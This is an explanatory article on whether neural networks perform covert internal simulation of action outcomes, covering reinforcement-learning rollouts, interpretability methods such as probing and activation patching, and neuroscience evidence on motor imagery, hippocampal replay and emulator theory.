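# Covert Simulation in Neural Networks and Whether Visible Reasoning Reflects It

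## What would count as covert simulation in a neural network?

Covert simulation is internal computation that predicts what an action would lead to, without performing the action or writing the prediction down. For example, a person at a kerb can imagine stepping out, foresee an approaching car reaching the same spot, and stay put, without an observer seeing the imagined step or the prediction. Psychologists call an act "covert" when someone carries it out internally without expressing it, and the word doesn't imply deceit. Whether artificial neural networks do something comparable now matters in practice because the most capable ones write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and people read those passages to learn what the network is doing. If a network also predicts and compares outcomes in its internal computation, the written reasoning may leave some of that out.

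### Tokens, layers and written reasoning

A neural network turns one set of numbers into another through a series of layers. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are pieces of text such as short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, and each layer revises the list. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and one complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

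Most current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the computation in a transformer as a running sum. At every token position the model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, and layer ℓ adds two terms to it:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP term comes from a small network, called a multilayer perceptron, that transforms the information already at that position. Because the layers work by adding, researchers can examine what any one component contributed, and they can add or subtract their own changes.

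One forward pass yields one token. A program appends it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Each new pass can use the tokens written so far, which anyone can read, as well as the activations at earlier positions, which it reaches through attention and which people can't read directly.

A chain of thought is text in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Reasoning models are language models that developers train, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write such text at length. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates this explicit reasoning from implicit reasoning, in which a model takes several inferential steps within its activations and writes only the result. A prediction that appears in a chain of thought is not covert, even if the company running the model hides the text from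 its users. Tests of faithfulness separately examine how closely the text matches the computation that produced the answer.

### What a rollout is

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has an exact vocabulary for simulated action. Let s be the present state and a an action open to the agent. A transition function f gives the state that would follow:

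s′ = f(s, a)

A value function V assigns each state a number, the reward the agent can expect from there on. An agent that looks one step ahead computes f(s, a) for every available action, applies V to each result, and takes the action with the highest score:

a* = argmaxₐ V(f(s, a))

To look further ahead, the agent feeds the predicted state back into f. From a starting state s₀ and imagined actions a₀, a₁ and so on, it computes s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), then s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), and can continue for any number of steps. This sequence of predicted states is a rollout. Neuroscientists also use the word. For example, *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* applies it to mental simulation in people. Neuroscientists use "emulator" or "forward model" for a mechanism that predicts the next state, as f does.

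Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general version, in which chance may affect the next state and each step may bring a reward. The agent adds up the predicted rewards along each path and uses V to estimate the rewards beyond the last predicted state. It then takes only the first action of the best path, observes the new state, and plans again. Exhaustive search to depth d takes time on the order of (|S| × |A|)ᵈ, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Even without chance, four possible moves at each of ten steps make 4¹⁰ sequences, a little over a million. A network that simulates may well follow only a few branches, and only roughly.

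The engineers of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, gave it a learned transition function and a search procedure that calls it, so its simulation is not covert. Nobody built either into an ordinary language model. Covert simulation there would require that training produced something that does the same job, and that it does this job while the model is making a choice. Murphy distinguishes such decision-time planning from background planning, in which simulated rollouts supply practice data for improving a policy, the rule that maps states to actions. An agent trained through background planning may still choose its actions without simulating anything.

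### Five claims of rising strength

"The network plans" can mean several things, and it is easy to take evidence for a weak reading as evidence for a strong one. It helps to separate five claims:

1. The activations carry information about a later output.
2. That information changes what the network produces before it reaches that output.
3. The network represents the result of an action, the state s′ that would follow.
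4. The network chains several such results, with each predicted state as the starting point for the next.
5. The network compares alternative chains, and the comparison affects which action it takes.

The studies discussed below fall at different points on this scale.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives precise versions of the first two claims for language models. The researchers study features, which are directions in the model's activations extracted by a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Claim 1 corresponds to a feature encoding a future token, which means that the token ranks near the top when the researchers convert the feature's direction into scores over the model's vocabulary. To test claim 2, they subtract the feature at an early position and let the model continue writing. Claim 2 holds only if the next token changes,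 at least one token on the way to the future token changes, and the future token disappears from the text. If a feature encodes the future token but matters only just before that token appears, they call it improvisation. They leave some cases undecided, such as when the token is already in the prompt or when the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

Meeting claim 2 amounts to latent planning, which does not yet involve predicted consequences. A predicted consequence is derived from a candidate action and has to vary with it, unlike a target fixed in advance. In a language model, the action is writing a word and the resulting state is the longer text, so one could argue that representing a later word is already representing a result. Evidence for claim 3 should still show that the represented result varies with the candidate action.

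Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a standard near the top of the scale. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and looked in the network for two facts about each square: from which side the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The steps are the agent's own future behaviour, so they bear on claim 1. The pushes also affect the boxes, so they bear on claim 3, but they still describe only the future that the agent goes on to bring about. Showing that it considered and rejected other futures would need separate evidence.

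The claims on this scale do not strictly build on one another. A network could represent the result of an action without using it, in which case claim 3 would be true but matter little. Claims 3 to 5 need evidence from an intervention, as claim 2 does. With that evidence, claim 3 is the minimum for covert simulation, and claim 4 describes a rollout.

### An agent in a corridor

Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with food in cell 5. An agent stands in cell 3 and can step left or right.

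Suppose the agent acts from a memorised table with one entry per cell. It looks up the entry for cell 3, which is "right", and does no other computation. Now suppose the agent acts by rollout. It computes f(3, left) = 2 and f(3, right) = 4. Its value function is the negative of the distance to the food, so V(2) = −3 and V(4) = −1. Because V(4) is larger, the agent steps right.

Both agents step right from cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, so we cannot tell them apart by watching them walk to the food.

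An observer could test the agents by moving the food to cell 1. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that a system that caches values in a look-up table cannot adjust to a changed environment until it has experienced the consequences, while a system with a model can adjust quickly. The rollout agent, with V now measuring distance to cell 1, turns left at once, and the table agent keeps walking right. But this test identifies only a small table. A table with an entry for every combination of cell and food position would also send its agent left at once, and for any finite set of situations some table reproduces the behaviour exactly. Real experiments face the same difficulty. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) shows by simulation that, under certain conditions, strategies without a model can look like strategies with one on the two-step task, which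 psychologists use to tell planning from habit. Pan and colleagues describe shortcuts in language models, where direct associations between the first and last items in a chain of facts let a model answer correctly with no intermediate step.

There is still a case for judging by behaviour. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition should exclude an agent that effectively plans merely because it has no explicit model. They looked for outward signs of planning, such as solving more puzzles after extra thinking time. Such signs are useful evidence. A complete table of moves for a hard puzzle would be impossibly large, so success on many new puzzles makes memorisation unlikely. But that success does not rule out good rules of thumb, and it cannot show whether anything in the network represented cell 4 before the agent moved there.

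An intervention can distinguish the rollout agent from the table agent. Suppose researchers find the activations that encode the rollout agent's prediction that stepping left leads to cell 2, and overwrite them with the pattern for cell 5. The agent now compares V(5) = 0 with V(4) = −1 and steps left, away from the food, although its view of the corridor has not changed. The same intervention does not make the table agent step left. A researcher might still work out "cell 2" from its activations, since the agent is in cell 3 and 2 is 3 minus 1, but overwriting that pattern could at most corrupt the agent's record of its own position, and the table entries for cells 1 to 4 are all "right".

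The test targets the rejected action because changing the predicted result of the chosen action could also redirect the table agent, which predicts nothing. Once the table agent has looked up "right", its activations hold both its position and its coming move, which together give the next cell, 4. Replacing the pattern for "4 comes next" with the pattern for "2 comes next" would therefore amount to replacing "right" with "left", and the table agent would turn round. A careful experimenter would also try a change that ought to make no difference, such as making the predicted result of stepping right cell 5 instead of cell 4. If the rollout agent falters there as well, the intervention has probably done general damage.

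The rollout agent in this example meets claim 3 and compares its two options, but it looks only one step ahead. To meet claim 4, it would have to continue its prediction from cell 4 to cell 5 before moving.

### Reading and changing activations

In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which activations represent cell 2, if any do. Researchers usually find out with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information from activations. They record the activations h in many situations, note the property y that interests them in each, and fit a formula ŷ = g(Wh + b) that predicts y from h. High accuracy on new situations shows that a simple formula can extract the information from the activations. But a probe might work out the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw picture of the puzzle for comparison. A flexible enough classifier can also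 fit noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy.

Even a probe that passes both checks shows only that the information is present. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers fit the probe after training the network, so nothing ensures that the network's later layers use what the probe extracts. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or it may follow from something else that the network does use, as cell 2 follows from cell 3. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image-recognition networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers,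 replacing them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) intervened on the features that probes weight most heavily and concluded that many of them can be read by a probe but do not drive the model's behaviour. A smaller set influenced both the probe and the model.

Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses particular activations to produce its output. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy chosen activations from one run into the other, and let the rest of the computation proceed. If M is a score for the output, such as the model's preference for one answer over another, the effect of the patched components is M without the patch minus M with it. A large effect shows that something in those components influences the output, but not whether the activations carry the predicted state or only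 pass on a signal from elsewhere. Patching therefore works best with a probe. Researchers transplant only the part of the activations that the probe reads, then check whether the output changes as expected from the transplanted content.

Steering changes a network's activations from h to h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α is the strength. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the activations over examples of one behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of another. If steering reliably changes behaviour, the direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found in one setting may fail in another, and that steering can affect several features at once or work through a pathway the network does not normally use. Steering towards "left" would also turn the table agent as readily as the rollout agent, so changing a decision this way is weak evidence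 that the decision depends on a prediction. It would be much stronger evidence if steering a predicted outcome changed the decision accordingly.

In ablation, researchers remove a component or a representation to see what stops working. They may set activations to zero or to their average, or delete only the direction w that a probe has found, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. If performance collapses, the network needed what they removed, but if nothing changes, the network may still have used it, because large networks often hold the same information in several places. To test whether a proposed mechanism is sufficient, researchers keep only that mechanism, disrupt the rest of the network, and see whether the behaviour survives. Few mechanisms pass in full; Barez and colleagues estimate that an isolated circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour. *How Reliable are Causal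 Probing Interventions?* (2024) discusses interventions that leave some of the targeted information behind or damage other properties correlated with it. In the corridor, deleting "cell 2" might also damage "cell 3", and an agent that then hesitates may only have lost track of where it is.

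## How do researchers show that a brain rehearses an action without performing it?

Researchers look for measurable signs that imagining an action uses some of the same processes as performing it. They need these signs because people do not always describe their own mental processes accurately, and animals cannot describe theirs.

Much of this work starts from motor simulation theory, which the French neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod developed from the 1990s onwards. The theory concerns motor imagery, which is imagining a movement without making it. O'Shea and Moran (2017), in *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?*, reduce it to three postulates. First, every action has a covert stage, which contains the goal, the motor plan and the expected consequences, and an overt stage, in which the muscles carry it out. Second, the covert stage can run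 on its own. Third, when it does, it relies on the same mechanisms as the real action, except that the brain inhibits the movement.

Jeannerod's covert stage includes the consequences of the action, so it would satisfy claim 3 on the scale above, which requires a represented result. Most of the experiments test only whether an imagined movement shares the planning and commands of a real one. This is a narrower claim, because a brain could in principle rehearse a command without working out what it would lead to.

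### How long an imagined movement takes

If imagining a movement involves the same planning as making it, whatever slows the real movement should also slow the imagined one. Psychologists call measuring these durations mental chronometry. Decety and Jeannerod (1995), in *Mentally simulated movements in virtual reality*, asked 15 people to imagine walking towards gates of different apparent widths at three apparent distances in a virtual environment. The researchers measured the time from a starting sound until participants gave a signal in response. Distance affected the times, and narrower gates took longer. Changing a gate's width doesn't change the length of the imagined path, so path length cannot explain the extra time. Real walkers slow down when they have to be accurate, and the imagined walks seem to have slowed in the same way.

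For movements towards a target, this trade-off between speed and accuracy has an exact form, known as Fitts's law. If the target has width W and lies at distance A, the movement time MT is

MT = a + b × log₂(2A / W)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement. Halving the width of the target adds one unit of difficulty and so adds b to the time.

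Czilczer, Sachse and Dahm (2026), in *One size Fitts' all?*, tested 30 students on a task of this kind. Participants tapped back and forth between a central circle and five targets arranged around it, or only imagined doing so. They pressed the space bar with the other hand at each real or imagined tap, so the researchers could time both in the same way. The targets came in five widths, halving from 224 pixels to 14. With a stylus, the coefficients of the fitted model imply that each unit of difficulty added about 63 milliseconds to a real movement and 62 to an imagined one. With a computer mouse, the figures were about 117 and 70. Imagined mouse movements still slowed as the targets shrank, but by much less than real ones. The researchers had expected the mouse to cause trouble, partly because an imagined movement gives no visual feedback when the cursor overshoots.

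The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected to drawing conclusions about mental processes from times like these. He argued that someone asked to imagine walking through a narrow gate takes this as a request to reproduce what a real walk would be like. The person knows, perhaps without being able to say it, that people slow down for narrow gaps, and so waits longer before giving the signal. The times would then reflect this tacit knowledge, and the person need not have simulated anything. The same problem arose in the corridor example, where the table held moves instead of durations. Czilczer and colleagues accept that tacit knowledge could in principle produce the results.

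People can judge how long a movement should take while sitting still. In *Fitts's Law Holds for Action Perception*, participants watched displays of a person moving an arm between two targets and judged whether anyone could move that fast without missing. The times they judged just possible matched Fitts's law almost perfectly (r² = 0.96), and the match was nearly as close for a robot arm (r² = 0.93). Observers might simulate the movements they watch or simply know how fast an arm can go, and either would explain the result.

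In defense of simulation, Czilczer and colleagues point to children with developmental coordination disorder, whose real movements follow Fitts's law but whose imagined movements do not. *Mentally represented motor actions in normal aging* (2005), which compared groups with mean ages of 22, 64.8 and 73.2, also found that older people's imagined movements departed from the law. If participants merely looked at the targets and estimated a time, it is not obvious why these groups would depart from it. Pylyshyn could answer that their tacit knowledge is poor or out of date. Bodily responses are harder for him to explain. O'Shea and Moran cite evidence that heart and breathing rates rise in proportion to imagined running speed, and people have little voluntary control over most such responses.

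The tacit-knowledge account has the most trouble explaining a result about motor learning. When a force pushes the hand to one side on some reaches and to the other side on others, people normally struggle to learn to compensate for both, because learning one interferes with learning the other. They can learn both if each force goes with a different follow-through movement. *Imagery of movements immediately following performance allows learning of motor skills* (2018) found that imagining the follow-through is enough, even when participants know they will not make it. Knowing how long a follow-through takes would not help anyone resist a sideways push. The imagined movement evidently changed the state of the motor system, although the experiment does not show that participants predicted where the movement would end.

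### Shared regions and shared content

Brain imaging tests more directly whether imagined and real movements use the same brain regions. Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory*, pooled 697 imaging papers: 71 on performing movements, 134 on imagining them, and 492 on working memory (holding information in mind and operating on it). They mapped the regions that each kind of task reliably activated and compared the maps. Performing movements activated 28 per cent of the volume that imagining them activated, whereas working memory activated 60 per cent of it. Much of this gap arose because the working-memory network was about two and a half times as large as the network for performing movements, and a larger network tends to overlap more with any other. When the researchers matched the networks for size, the figures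 were 32 per cent for performing movements and 36 per cent for working memory.

Jeannerod's claim that imagining and doing rely on the same mechanisms therefore looks too strong. The psychologist Scott Glover and his colleagues have proposed a motor-cognitive model instead, in which imagined and real movements share a planning stage but are then controlled differently. Sensory feedback guides a real movement, while an imagined one takes conscious effort to build up and maintain. Van Caenegem and colleagues describe two experiments that support this model. Imagined movements took longer when people did mental arithmetic, and also when magnetic pulses disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that working memory relies on. Neither intervention affected real movements. If imagining an action were simply performing it with the output blocked, real movements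 should have slowed too. The experiments don't count against a shared planning stage.

The same brain region can be active during two tasks but do different things in each. Imai, Shinozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Shared neural representation between motor execution and kinesthetic imagery*, tested whether patterns of brain activity carry the same information when people move and when they imagine moving. Ten men tapped with one of four fingers in a scanner and later imagined the same tapping, while electrodes on their forearms recorded any small real movements. The researchers focused on the primary motor cortex, which sends many of the brain's commands towards the muscles. They trained a classifier to identify the tapping finger from activity in this area, then tested it on the imagined taps. They also trained it on imagined taps and tested it on real ones. The classifier was correct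 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and reached 37.5 per cent in a second group of 14 people. These scores are modest, and the researchers conclude that the two representations are partly similar but not equivalent. However, only 18 per cent of 122 earlier studies had detected any activation of this area during imagery, so the pattern of activity may reveal content that its overall level does not.

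*Imagination is more than sensory replay* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes a study that collected over 60 hours of brain scans from eight people, who imagined speech and scenes such as a castle on a hill. Brain activity during imagination overlapped with activity during real perception in association areas, which interpret and combine information, but not in the early sensory areas that first receive it. Scenes and speech also engaged different networks. Rodrigo Braga, the senior author, says the result refines rather than refutes the idea that imagery reactivates sensory areas. The participants did not imagine movements, so the study does not test Jeannerod's theory directly, but it suggests that a brain can represent an imagined event by its meaning and leave out much of the sensory detail.

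### Commands that stop before the muscles

Jeannerod's theory also implies that the brain prepares commands for particular muscles and then holds them back. The simplest check is to record electrical activity in the muscles while someone imagines using them. *Imagining is Not Doing but Involves Specific Motor Commands* (Guillot, Di Rienzo and colleagues, 2012) lists 22 sets of results with no muscle activity above the resting level and 19 with some. Electrodes on the skin can miss faint signals, which may explain part of the disagreement. Where activity appears, it often matches what the person imagines. For example, imagining lifting a 9 kg dumbbell produced more activity than imagining lifting a 4.5 kg one.

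Researchers can also test the pathway from the brain to the muscles by delivering a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex and measuring the twitch it causes. The twitch is larger when the pathway is already partly active. Guillot and colleagues report that imagining a movement enlarges the twitch in the muscles that the movement would use and leaves other muscles unaffected. When people imagined bending and straightening the elbow, the twitch in the biceps grew only while they imagined bending. General excitement is unlikely to explain this result, because it would not follow the imagined movement so closely.

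The responses are not always limited to the muscles used in the imagined action. In *Corticospinal excitability for hand muscles during motor imagery of foot*, Kato and Kanosue (2017) had 12 people imagine flexing a foot at 10, 40 or 80 per cent of full strength, and responses in their hand muscles grew with the imagined effort. It is also unclear whether people with larger responses are better at imagining movements. According to Moreno-Verdú, Boidequin and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between corticospinal excitability and behavioural measures of movement imagery ability*, earlier studies of that link had fewer than 25 participants each and produced conflicting results.

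If the brain prepares commands for an action it only imagines, why does the body stay still? Jeannerod called this the problem of inhibition of execution. It arises in covert speech, the silent talking that often accompanies reading or planning. Speaking aloud requires a sequence of commands to the tongue, lips and larynx, so if silent speech uses the same circuits, it should produce sound. In *The Role of Motor Inhibition During Covert Speech Production*, Nalborczyk, Debarnot and colleagues (2022) favour the explanation that frontal regions and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, actively suppress the commands. They cite a patient with damage to both parietal lobes who made hand movements when asked only to imagine them. Guillot and colleagues add that the patient was unaware of these movements, which were more accurate than the patient's deliberate ones. This is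 what one would expect if the damage had disrupted inhibition, though the evidence comes from only one patient.

A rival explanation is that the commands are too weak from the start to reach the muscles, so the brain has nothing to suppress. Nalborczyk and colleagues reply that something must still keep the commands weak. Van Caenegem and colleagues discuss recordings from electrodes in the primary motor cortex that suggest another explanation. During real and imagined wrist movements, the combined activity of many neurons split into three independent parts: one common to both, one present only in real movement and one present only in imagery. The part specific to imagery unfolded over time much as a real movement does, but along directions that do not drive the muscles, so the brain would not need a separate mechanism to suppress it.

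Inner speech may sometimes involve no motor command. Nalborczyk and colleagues distinguish imagining speaking from imagining hearing speech, which can draw on stored sounds. They compare this use of memory to memoization, in which a program saves the result of a computation and reuses it instead of computing it again. They expect people to simulate when a task is new or difficult and to rely on memory when it is familiar. If so, a person could simulate a silent sentence on one occasion and retrieve it from memory on another, perhaps without noticing the difference.

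O'Shea and Moran accept that imagined and real actions correspond closely, but object that "simulation" names a mechanism without describing it. Jeannerod did not specify when or how inhibition acts, or how an imagined action ends when its goal is never reached. Overlapping brain regions do not favour his theory over its competitors, because Rick Grush's theory of emulators and Germund Hesslow's theory of learned associations also involve the motor system. *Imagining the way forward* (2022), a review of five theories, adds that the lack of detail makes motor simulation theory hard to falsify.

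### Rats at a junction and monkeys keeping a beat

Animal experiments avoid the problem of participants playing along with instructions to imagine something, because rats receive no such instructions. They also let researchers record from individual neurons. The hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular spot. Researchers can decode a location from the cells that are firing, and it is usually close to where the rat is. But when rats in a maze with T-shaped junctions had to choose a path, the decoded location moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other.

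Rats at such junctions often pause and turn their heads towards one option and then another. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought they were trying out the options in their minds, and psychologists call the behaviour vicarious trial and error. *The hippocampus and exploration* (2012) reports that rats don't do this while they are choosing at random, do it often while their performance is improving, and stop once they have mastered the task. This pattern would make sense if rats simulate the options until they have a habit to rely on.

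Kenneth Kay and colleagues found a more regular version of these sequences, in which the activity switched between two possible paths about eight times a second. According to *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, from Neuroscience News, the switching grew stronger as the rats approached the decision point but did not appear to directly control which path they took. A sweep through successive locations looks like a rollout, as in claim 4, and the alternation provides the competing options that claim 5 requires. The recordings do not show that the rat compares the options or acts on the comparison.

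Damaging the hippocampus gives some causal evidence. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately in a task where the location of the reward kept changing. Intact rats looked back and forth more before they had located the reward than afterwards, and the damage altered this behaviour. The hippocampus therefore matters for such choices, but damaging it removes memory of the maze along with any simulation of it, so the rats may have forgotten where the reward was.

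Mehrdad Jazayeri's group at MIT looked for an internal simulator in monkeys by separating processes that normally happen together. As MIT News reported in *Controlling our internal world*, the monkeys saw three flashes in a steady rhythm and learned to move their eyes when a fourth would have come. As the researchers expected, activity in the frontal cortex between the third flash and the eye movement controlled when the eyes moved. They were surprised to find similar activity before the third flash, when the monkeys made no response. They interpret this earlier activity as a covert plan that lets the brain anticipate the flash and correct its timing when the flash arrives.

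The monkeys seem to have used the machinery for a timed movement without moving. But they were predicting the time of a flash that would come whatever they did, so the result does not establish claim 3. The rats' sweeps down alternative paths come closer to establishing it.

### Five tests that carry over to networks

Timing evidence has to take a different form in a network, because every forward pass goes through the same number of layers however hard the problem is. But the amount of computation the network needs can vary. A network that works through a route one step at a time should need more layers or more passes for a longer route, and it should fail on long routes first if researchers cut the computation short. Pylyshyn's objection applies here too, because the network may have learned that long routes are hard and may be spending the extra computation on something other than the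 steps of the route.

Researchers can test for shared machinery using Imai and colleagues' method of training a classifier on real taps and testing it on imagined ones. In the corridor, they would train a probe to read "cell 2" from the activations while the agent stands in cell 2, then apply it while the agent stands in cell 3, before it chooses a move. If the probe detects cell 2, it is less likely to be computing the answer itself, because none of its training examples link "step left from cell 3" with "cell 2".

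Suppressed output means that a network's activations represent an action the network does not take. For example, a language model might represent a possible next word without making that word more likely to appear. As in the motor cortex, the representation may lie along directions that have little effect on the output, so there need not be a separate component that blocks the action.

Decodable content is most informative when it includes an option the network later rejects, as when the sweeps ran down both arms of the maze. The order in which the predicted states appear is also informative, since a rollout has to reach cell 4 before cell 5. The Northwestern results are a reason to look for abstract content as well. A network might represent that a move leads to a dead end without representing the squares along the way, and a probe trained to read individual squares would miss this.

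Researchers learn most from a disturbance when its effects are selective. Mental arithmetic slowed imagined movements but not real ones, and disturbing a network's predictions should likewise impair only the choices that depend on them. Damaging a rat's hippocampus cannot target a single predicted outcome, but researchers can try to do this in a network by overwriting activations, as in the corridor example.

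## How does an emulator work, and must a simulating system contain one?

An emulator takes a state and a command and returns the state or sensation that should follow, as the function f does for the agent in the corridor. In *The emulation theory of representation*, Grush (2004) argues that brains contain emulators and use them to guide real movements. On this theory, the brain imagines a movement by running the same emulator with the body disconnected. Other researchers think that a brain can simulate without a separate emulator. The dispute affects whether researchers studying neural networks should look for a distinct component that makes predictions or for predictions that arise in the same circuits that choose the action.

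### Commands, copies and predicted sensations

When a fly steers left, the view sweeps to the right across its eyes. A gust of wind that turns the fly left has the same effect, but the fly should steer back only if the wind caused the turn. In 1950 the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, and uses the copy to tell which sensations the animal itself produced. The copy is called an efference copy, because efferent signals run outward from the brain. Roger Sperry published much the same idea in the same year.

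The brain cannot simply subtract a copy of the command from the sensation, because the command concerns muscles, while the sensation may concern movement across the retina. In a commentary published with Grush's article, Daniel Merfeld credits Richard Held with recognising this problem in 1961. An emulator, or forward model, converts the copy into the sensation that the movement should produce.

Control engineers distinguish two mappings. The forward mapping runs from the current state and a command to the next state, and a real arm implements it by moving. The inverse mapping runs from a desired state to the command that would produce it, and the controller must compute it. An emulator reproduces the forward mapping inside the control system, so the controller can receive predicted feedback without waiting for signals from the limb. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (Grush,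 2002) uses this to explain how people can correct fast reaching movements before feedback from the arm arrives. A brain with an emulator could also test several motor plans in it and select one by its predicted outcome, which is the kind of comparison claim 5 requires.

For control, it doesn't matter how the emulator produces its output. Grush allows that it could be a large look-up table of past commands and their results, but favours an "articulated" emulator, whose parts correspond to variables such as elbow angle and influence one another as those variables do. The look-up table complicates the contrast between memory and simulation in the corridor example. The memorised table there held moves, but a table that recorded the result of each move, such as that going left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, would be an emulator, and an agent that chained its entries together would be performing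 a rollout.

### Predict, compare, correct

Predictions and the senses can both be wrong, so a good estimate of the body's state combines them. Grush models this on the Kalman filter, a method from the 1960s for estimating a changing state from imperfect measurements. He illustrates it with a ship's navigation team. The team takes the last estimated position, adds the effect of the engine and rudder, and marks on a map where the ship should be. It then takes bearings on landmarks and moves the mark part of the way towards the position they indicate. The team should move the mark further when the currents are less predictable or the bearings are more accurate.

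In one dimension the arithmetic is simple. Let x be the estimated position and P its variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A command u should change the position by u. Unpredictable disturbances, called process noise, have variance Q, and errors in the sensor reading z have variance R. The filter first predicts:

x′ = x + u

P′ = P + Q

It then compares the prediction with the reading and corrects it by a fraction K of the difference. This fraction is the gain:

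K = P′ / (P′ + R)

x⁺ = x′ + K(z − x′)

P⁺ = (1 − K)P′

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 with variance 1 and commands a step of length 1. Let the process noise be 1 and the sensor noise 2. The predicted position is 1, with variance 2, so K = 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. If the sensor reads 1.4, the filter moves the estimate halfway from 1 to 1.4, which gives 1.2. The variance returns to 1, and will do so after every later step as long as readings keep arriving. With a nearly perfect sensor, R would be close to 0 and K close to 1, so the estimate would follow the readings.

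### Imagining with the senses shut off

In Grush's account of imagery, the brain makes two changes to this scheme. It sets K to 0, so the senses don't affect the estimate, and it stops the commands from reaching the muscles. The emulator then runs on efference copies alone. In the example, three imagined steps take the estimate to 1, 2 and 3, while the variance grows to 2, 3 and 4. After n steps the variance is 1 + n, because each step adds process noise and no reading reduces it. The estimate is still a single number after 99 steps, but its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, has risen from about 1.4 after the first step to 10.

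This is a mild case, because the formula assumes that the emulator is right on average. If real steps were only 0.9 long, an emulator that added 1 each time would be 9.9 too far ahead after 99 steps, and the calculated variance would not include this error. Errors can also multiply. If any deviation doubles at each step, the predicted variance is 4P + Q, and three imagined steps take it from 1 to 5, 21 and 85. Long rollouts therefore tend to drift from what would really happen, so a system that uses them has reason to look only a few steps ahead or to check its predictions against the world often. An exact emulator in a world without chance does not drift, so the corridor agent could predict a thousand steps without error.

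An experiment by Daniel Wolpert and colleagues may have detected this kind of drift in people. Participants moved a hand without seeing it and then estimated where it was. They overestimated how far it had gone, and the error grew as the movements lengthened from half a second to about one second, then shrank for longer ones. Wolpert's group concluded that the estimate rests at first on predictions, whose errors accumulate until feedback from the arm begins to correct them. Mark Latash and Anatol Feldman dispute this in their commentary, arguing that the errors can arise without an emulator.

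### Does the motor system need something to drive?

Grush contrasts the emulation theory with the simulation theory of Jeannerod and others, which he defines as the view that activity in the brain's motor centres alone is enough to produce imagery. He compares this to a pilot who moves controls connected to neither an aircraft nor a flight simulator and still expects the instruments to respond. In the emulation theory, the controls are connected to a flight simulator, which turns each movement into mock instrument readings.

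His main argument is that a plan and a sensation have different formats. A motor plan specifies muscle tensions or joint angles, whereas imagining a movement produces something like the feeling of a limb in motion. Only the body or a model of it could turn the plan into the sensation. In visual imagery, for example, twisting an imagined "d" presumably takes the same motor command as twisting an imagined "b", but the resulting images differ. The image must therefore depend on the state the command acts on as well as on the command.

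Grush also appeals to phantom limbs, which some people continue to feel after an amputation. Those who can't move their phantom had often lost the use of the real limb to paralysis some time before the amputation. An emulator has to keep learning because bodies change, and in these patients it would have learned that commands to the limb have no effect. The patients still seem able to plan the movement, so if imagining a movement were only planning it, their inability to move the phantom would be hard to explain. But Barbara Tomasino and colleagues cite a man born without a hand who could imagine moving both hands, although no feedback from the missing hand could have trained an emulator.

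An illusion provides better evidence that imagery produces mock sensations. Vibrating a wrist tendon about 83 times a second makes people feel the wrist bending while it stays still. Norihiro Sadato and Eiichi Naito describe an experiment in which participants imagined bending the wrist during the vibration. The felt bend grew when they imagined bending in the same direction as the illusion and shrank when they imagined the opposite. The imagined movement evidently had an effect in the same format as a sensation, but the result doesn't show that a separate model produced that effect.

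Grush may also have overstated the contrast. He concedes that some simulation theorists might mean something like emulation, and Jeannerod's covert stage includes the expected consequences of the action. So Jeannerod's theory is compatible with an emulator, though it does not describe one.

### Objections to the emulation theory

The argument from format assumes that brains plan in terms of muscles or joints. Opher Donchin and Amir Raz cite evidence that brains plan reaching movements in visual coordinates, and Ricarda Schubotz and Yves von Cramon point to theories in which people plan an action by representing its desired effect. If plans are already in sensory terms, the brain has nothing to translate. However, representing a desired effect is different from predicting what an action will do. The corridor agent has the same goal of reaching the food whether it considers stepping left or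 right, while its predictions for the two steps would differ.

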